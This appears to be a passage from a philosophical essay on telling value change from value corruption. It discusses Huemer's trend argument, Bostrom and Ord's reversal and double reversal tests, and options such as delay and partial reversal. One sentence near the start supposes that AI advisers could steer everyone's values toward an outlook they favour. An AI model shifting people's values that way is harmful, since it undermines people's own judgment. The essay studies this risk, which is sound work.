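The trend itself gives evaluators much less reassurance. If rising wealth changed opinion on nine issues in a hundred countries, evaluators have closer to one observation than to 900. The worldwide pattern is also less uniform than Huemer suggests. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries moved apart between 1981 and 2022 on questions such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. And a future corruption could have all three of Huemer's signs. If people everywhere consulted similar AI advisers for two centuries, their values might change steadily, in every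 country, towards one coherent outlook that the advisers happened to favour.

### The reversal test

An alarm can also mislead people who are merely attached to the values they know. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for whatever already exists. It cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose the other group's.

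The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing it would be bad should explain why the present level is better than the levels near it. Most levels are not the best, so Bostrom and Ord suspect bias if the person has no explanation. An American bioethics council, for example, worried about much longer human lives but said it would not wish for shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord asked why the current length should be ideal.

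People can sometimes answer the challenge. Changing may cost too much, as it might if the United States switched to metric units, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord devised a *double reversal test* to take account of such reasons. In their example, poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison unexpectedly begins to clear, and people will become cleverer than they originally were unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there was a strong case for the treatment even without the poison.

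We can use the simple test to question a preference for past or present values. Suppose average concern for strangers has fallen from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale. Someone who wants to restore 7 should explain why 9 would not be better, and someone content with 5 should explain why 3 would be worse.

But the test assumes that people can judge each level by something other than the level they are at. Intelligence can change while people go on wanting roughly the same things from it. When the thing that changes is a value, it also changes the judgment. Suppose a person whose own concern for strangers is *v* rates a society with level *x* by how close it is to their own:

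rating = −(*x* − *v*)²

A founder with *v* = 7 rates 7 at 0 and both 5 and 9 at −4. Her successor with *v* = 5 rates 5 at 0 and both 3 and 7 at −4. Each thinks the familiar level is best, so both fail the reversal test. But neither has made the error the test is meant to catch, because people's own values naturally seem best when judged by those same values. The double reversal has the same weakness. If a drug in the water had lowered people's concern for strangers, those who grew up with the drug might want to keep it there.

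The test is more useful when the founders and their successors share a further aim. If both want fewer people to starve abroad, they can ask whether more concern for strangers would help, and judge the answer by the number of deaths. The test is less useful for yes-or-no questions and for very large changes. Bostrom and Ord note that a wide range of levels is more likely to include a best one, so preferring one in the middle is less suspicious.

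### What to do when nobody can tell

A reference usually reveals a change in values only after the change has happened. People who can't tell whether the change was corruption can still choose how far to act on their new values.

The society can *delay* any step that would be hard to undo. Suppose a permanent law based on the new values would do 10 units of good a year for the next century if the change was an improvement, and 10 units of harm a year if it was corruption. The society can pass the law now, or investigate for ten years and then decide with a 90 percent chance of being right.

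| | Expected result of passing the law now | Expected result of investigating first |
|---|---|---|
| Both earlier checks raised an alarm (69% chance of corruption) | −385 | +187 |
| Neither did (4% chance of corruption) | +923 | +775 |

Delay is clearly better after two alarms and worse after none. If the change was an improvement, waiting always loses ten years of benefit, and here it adds a 10 percent chance of permanently rejecting a good law. The calculation assumes that the investigators can learn something. If they share the corruption and would confirm their own values, the delay would only postpone the harm. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone does not favour waiting, since a change may also turn out much better than expected.

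A *partial reversal* moves policy some of the way back. If a country has halved its foreign aid as concern for strangers declined, it could restore half the cut. This limits the damage from a mistake in either direction but guarantees some damage. If the decline was an improvement, perhaps because people had learned that much of the aid was propping up dictators, the country would be funding some of that harm again. Compromise is worst when people's rights are at stake. Pennsylvania's gradual abolition law of 1780 did not free people who were already enslaved, and it let masters keep children later born to enslaved mothers as servants until they were 28.

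In a *trial by a subgroup*, some people act on the new values first while others wait. This exposes fewer people to a mistake and leaves others to judge the result from outside. But if the change is an improvement, everyone else goes without it until the trial ends, and a trial long enough to reveal a slow decline might last a generation. If everyone has already adopted the new values, volunteers would have to live by the old ones instead. If the new values were better, those volunteers and any children they raised would be worse off.

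Finally, people can *keep the old option available*, so that they or their descendants can return to it. They might preserve old institutions on a small scale, avoid irreversible treatments, or teach children how their ancestors defended their way of life. This usually delays an improvement least, but it takes money and attention for as long as it lasts, and it can let a bad practice return. The drawbacks are much greater if keeping the option open means letting people use it. For example, preserving the right to duel would get people killed, while preserving the rules of duelling in a library would take almost no money or effort. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed the former treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over an insult, conduct that Huemer calls unthinkable for respected politicians today.
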